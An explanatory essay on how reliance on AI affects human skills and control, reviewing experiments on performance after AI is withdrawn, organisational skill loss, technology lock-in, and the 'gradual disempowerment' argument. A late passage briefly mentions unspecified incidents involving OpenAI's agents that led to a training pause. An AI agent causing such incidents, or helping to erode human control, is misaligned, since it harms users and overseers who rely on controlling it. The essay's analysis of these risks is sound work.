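The timescales are estimates, and nobody has measured them for AI. There is no evidence that inherited dependence on AI has begun. Researchers have started to study personal skill by testing people without AI after they have used it.

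Such tests can measure two different things. A person may lose a skill they already had, or may never learn one because the AI did the work. Only the first resembles the decay of a function that cells no longer use. Both leave the person less capable without AI, but someone who once had the skill may need only a little practice to recover it.

### What happens when AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could simply ask for the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

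People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these final problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent.

Part of that gap came from the study's exclusion rule. It left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members.

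Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI became available. Among the 585 people they included, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had not. The gap had fallen from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in how often people skipped problems was not. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI also performed worse once it was gone.

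The results of the second experiment varied with how people said they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Change from pretest | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61 per cent | 65 per cent | Down 11 points | 13 per cent |
| For hints or explanations | 27 per cent | 76 per cent | Up 5 points | 5 per cent |
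| Did not use it | 12 per cent | 89 per cent | Up 11 points | 7 per cent |
| No assistant available | Not applicable | 77 per cent | Up 1 point | 7 per cent |

Because participants chose how to use the assistant, the table doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. Their choices appear to reflect differences between people. In the table, those who ignored the assistant did 12 points better than those who never had one, although neither group received any help from AI. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated in some way that the short pretest missed.

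Among people who asked for answers, the share of problems skipped rose by 11 points between the pretest and the final test, and the share solved fell by the same amount. Much of their decline could therefore reflect unwillingness to try. The researchers paid participants the same whatever they did and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so people with more at stake might have tried harder. A drop in effort might also pass quickly, but Liu and colleagues tested participants only minutes after removing the AI, so they could not tell whether it would last.

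In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had already found a similar effect among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without a tutor based on GPT-4. An ordinary chat version raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when students then took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving answers. It raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as students without AI.

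The researchers, not the students, decided who received which version, so the result is better evidence that design affects what people learn than the comparison of usage groups in Liu and colleagues' experiment. However, the exams followed soon after practice, and Bastani and colleagues did not test how quickly students could catch up. Liu and colleagues also cite 2025 research by André Barcaui that found lasting declines after undergraduates used AI for coursework. Lasting declines are more worrying than brief ones, but they do not show how people would respond to new practice without AI.

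In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied professional learning in 52 engineers. According to InfoQ (2026), most were junior, and all used the programming language Python every week. They completed two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them knew, so the experiment tested how well they learned something new, not whether they lost an old skill. One group used AI and the other wrote the code by hand, and both then took a quiz.

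The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the largest difference was in finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those who handed all the work to the AI had the lowest scores.

These engineers used the library only briefly. The experiment does not show whether they would have caught up after a month of regular use, or whether a job that allowed AI would ever have required them to. But if AI users cannot recognise faulty code, they cannot easily check the AI's work, so they have more reason to keep relying on it.

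The same harm to learning is harder to establish outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer and older groups of users practised differently, in a way consistent with AI-assisted practice. It ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in existing skill, but did not establish that AI was the cause.

### Loss and recovery among experienced workers

Doctors who already know how to do a procedure are a better test of lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

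Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After the centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, about six fewer patients in every 100.

This may be the most direct evidence that AI can weaken an existing professional skill, but it is observational, so the patients, the workload or other conditions could have changed between the two periods. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients. If their attention had merely adjusted to having help, it might have recovered after a few weeks without any, but the study did not follow them through such a period.

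Italy is a rare case of an entire country losing legal access to ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block the service there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50 per cent over the first two working days, then recovered.

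The recovery does not prove that the programmers had relearned how to work without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some people had probably regained access. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and most users had worked without it far longer than with it.

A later analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky covered more than 36,000 programmers and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after Italy's block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. It is therefore risky to treat the 50 per cent fall as the general effect of losing AI. The Italian case is best read as an example of how people respond to a short interruption early in a technology's adoption.

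None of these studies measured how long someone takes to recover a skill after years of using AI. Researchers could measure this by withdrawing AI from randomly chosen volunteers, testing them every week and comparing them with people who had continued to work unaided. A rapid return to the old level would suggest the skill had only lapsed. A slow return would mean that people must spend or lose more to become independent again.

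### When organisations forget

Individual skills can recover while experienced people are still available to practise and teach. An organisation may lose this ability to recover through staff turnover, even if nobody in it forgets anything. Suppose that everyone at a firm can work without AI when the firm adopts it, that 10 per cent of the staff leave each year, and that their replacements learn to work only with AI. The share of staff who could still work without AI would fall to 59 per cent after 5 years, 35 per cent after 10 years and 12 per cent after 20 years.

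While the firm still has experienced workers, it resembles a cell with a silent gene, because it could bring the unused skill back into use. Once the last of those workers leaves, the firm has to get the skill from outside or develop it again. Training some newcomers to work without AI would prevent this, much as developers can keep testing a function that their AI system does not currently use.

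Organisations also depend on one another, and the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can make a choice hard to reverse. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he considered two technologies that each become more valuable as more people adopt them, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. More users may mean better products, more trained workers and more compatible equipment.

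Suppose that technologies A and B attract users one at a time. Half of the users value A at 10 and B at 8 when nobody else uses either, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for newcomers. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, its extra users add more than 2 to its value, so even people who prefer B choose A. If the two types of user arrive at random, one technology gets that far ahead after about 440 arrivals on average, and every later arrival chooses it.

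Now suppose that 1,000 people use A and nobody uses B. Someone who prefers B gets 108 from A, but would get only 10 by switching alone. Even if B improved by 5 for everyone, a lone switcher would get only 15. If all 1,000 people switched together, those who prefer A would gain 3 and those who prefer B would gain 7. People can therefore stay with one technology even when all of them would be better off switching together to another.

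Firms could stay reliant on AI because the businesses and institutions around them adapt to it. Suppliers may design their software for AI, clients may come to expect faster work, and colleges may stop teaching older methods. A firm that gave up AI while others kept it would then do badly, even if its staff had lost no skill. This is closer to the view that groups last because their surroundings continue to favour them than to ratcheting, in which the parts of a group themselves become less suited to independence.

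Arthur's model explains how lock-in can happen, but not how common it is. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that lasting lock-in to a clearly worse technology is rare, because someone can usually profit by organising the switch. For example, a large company might pay its suppliers to change, or a government might set a date for everyone to switch. Dependence on AI also differs from dependence on a particular provider, since a firm that could not easily give up AI might still switch providers.

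Personal incentives can make the shared problem worse, because a person may gain from using AI in a way that leaves their group with fewer different ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) distinguishes using AI as a substitute, which produces the content, from using it as a complement to a person's own work. Substitution makes creative work easier to begin but tends to give everyone similar results. In the paper's model, substitution can spread when individuals compete, while competition between groups can favour people who remain the main producers of their work.

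Rainey suggests that competition between businesses could take this further. Businesses do not ordinarily reproduce as organisms do. But if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were all stored in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and the market could favour the AI systems that produced the most successful descendants. Staff who followed the system's routines would be more likely to keep their jobs.

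Firms that pass copies of their AI systems to new firms would meet more of the conditions for selection than a single AI service that everyone uses. However, workers could still live and reproduce outside the firm, and could move between employers. Selection would act mainly on ways of running a business. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to show that new firms with copied AI systems consistently resemble their parent firms, and that these inherited differences affect how many further firms they produce.

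### Gradual disempowerment

Reliance on AI could also become hard to undo because people lose influence over the organisations that would have to change. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, people lose control through many separate decisions to let AI do more, and no AI system needs to turn against them or try to take power.

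The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Businesses need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture spreads through people who choose what to repeat. This dependence gives people influence even where they can't vote, since they can strike, refuse to serve or stop buying.

If AI becomes a cheaper and better replacement for human work, competition pushes institutions to use it, because those that refuse may lose business or power to those that adopt it. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want. For instance, a state that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would lose less if its citizens stopped working.

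Effects in one area could reinforce those in another. Companies that gained wealth through automation could spend it on influencing laws, and AI-generated media could affect what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the ability to reverse the process without ever clearly deciding to give up control.

Gradual disempowerment is nearly the opposite of the mutual dependence that holds a cell together. A host cell needs its mitochondria, so harming them harms the cell. In gradual disempowerment, people continue to depend on institutions that no longer depend on them. Rainey also uses the example of mitochondria, warning that people could become subordinate in a human–AI individual, as the ancestors of mitochondria did in the cell. But mitochondria have remained essential to the cell, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that people might not remain essential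 to institutions.

One reply is that people would keep legal power even if their work lost its economic value. They could still vote, own shares and pass laws that tax automated companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. Retired people can already receive pensions and influence elections without working. But pensions and property rights depend on institutions to enforce them, and if the argument is right, institutions would have less reason to do so.

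Another reply is that AI could strengthen human control. Reliable AI advisers might help citizens understand complicated policy, notice when institutions ignore them and coordinate a response. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would then depend on who has access to such advisers and whose interests the advisers serve. Competition also need not favour full automation, because customers may prefer dealing with people and governments can restrict what companies do.

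These replies make disempowerment less certain but do not rule it out. The argument rests on a chain of steps, and each needs its own evidence. A rise in automation supports the claim that AI can replace labour, but showing that institutions had become less responsive would require other evidence, such as laws and public spending following voters' wishes less closely in places where the state relied less on human work.

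### What current reliance shows about exit cost

Companies that develop AI are among those that rely on it most heavily. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and its own models made the ratings behind the research estimate.

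If people lose access to AI, their output may fall by less than the share of the work AI was doing. Suppose a team used to write 100 units of code a month and now produces 200 with AI, of which AI writes 160 and the team writes 40. If the team lost the AI and went back to writing 100, its output would fall by 50 per cent, not 80. If it had also lost a quarter of its former ability, it would write 75 and its output would fall by 62.5 per cent.

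Most of the fall in this example comes from losing a useful tool, just as a farmer would get less done without a tractor. Only the last 12.5 points come from the team's lost ability. To estimate the exit cost, Anthropic or another company would have to measure how much its staff could do without AI and how quickly they improved. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure either. The team might also struggle to maintain AI-written code that nobody had fully understood, which would raise the exit cost further.

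Developers have at least shown that they can interrupt some of their own work. In September 2026, after incidents involving its agents, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and uses that gave those models access to tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI could make this decision alone, and it accepted the delay despite strong competition.

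The pause is therefore evidence that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping, but it is weak evidence about whether society could stop using AI. OpenAI was interrupting work on particular models and intended to resume. Its staff did not have to return to a way of working they had abandoned years earlier, and nobody measured what the company could do without any AI.

Withdrawing a widely used AI service would burden people who had no part in the decision. A hospital might need more doctors, a software company might miss its deadlines, and a school might have to change its lessons during the term. Some could switch to another provider, which would reduce the disruption but leave them just as dependent on AI. If several providers failed together, or a government restricted them all, those alternatives would disappear.

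Organisations could estimate how hard it would be to stop using AI by regularly working without it for a period. A hospital might have doctors perform a fixed share of colonoscopies without AI and track how many adenomas they found. A software team might ask engineers to repair a system without AI and record how long they took. If performance fell from one test to the next, the organisation would know that its dependence was growing while it still had experienced people who could reverse it.
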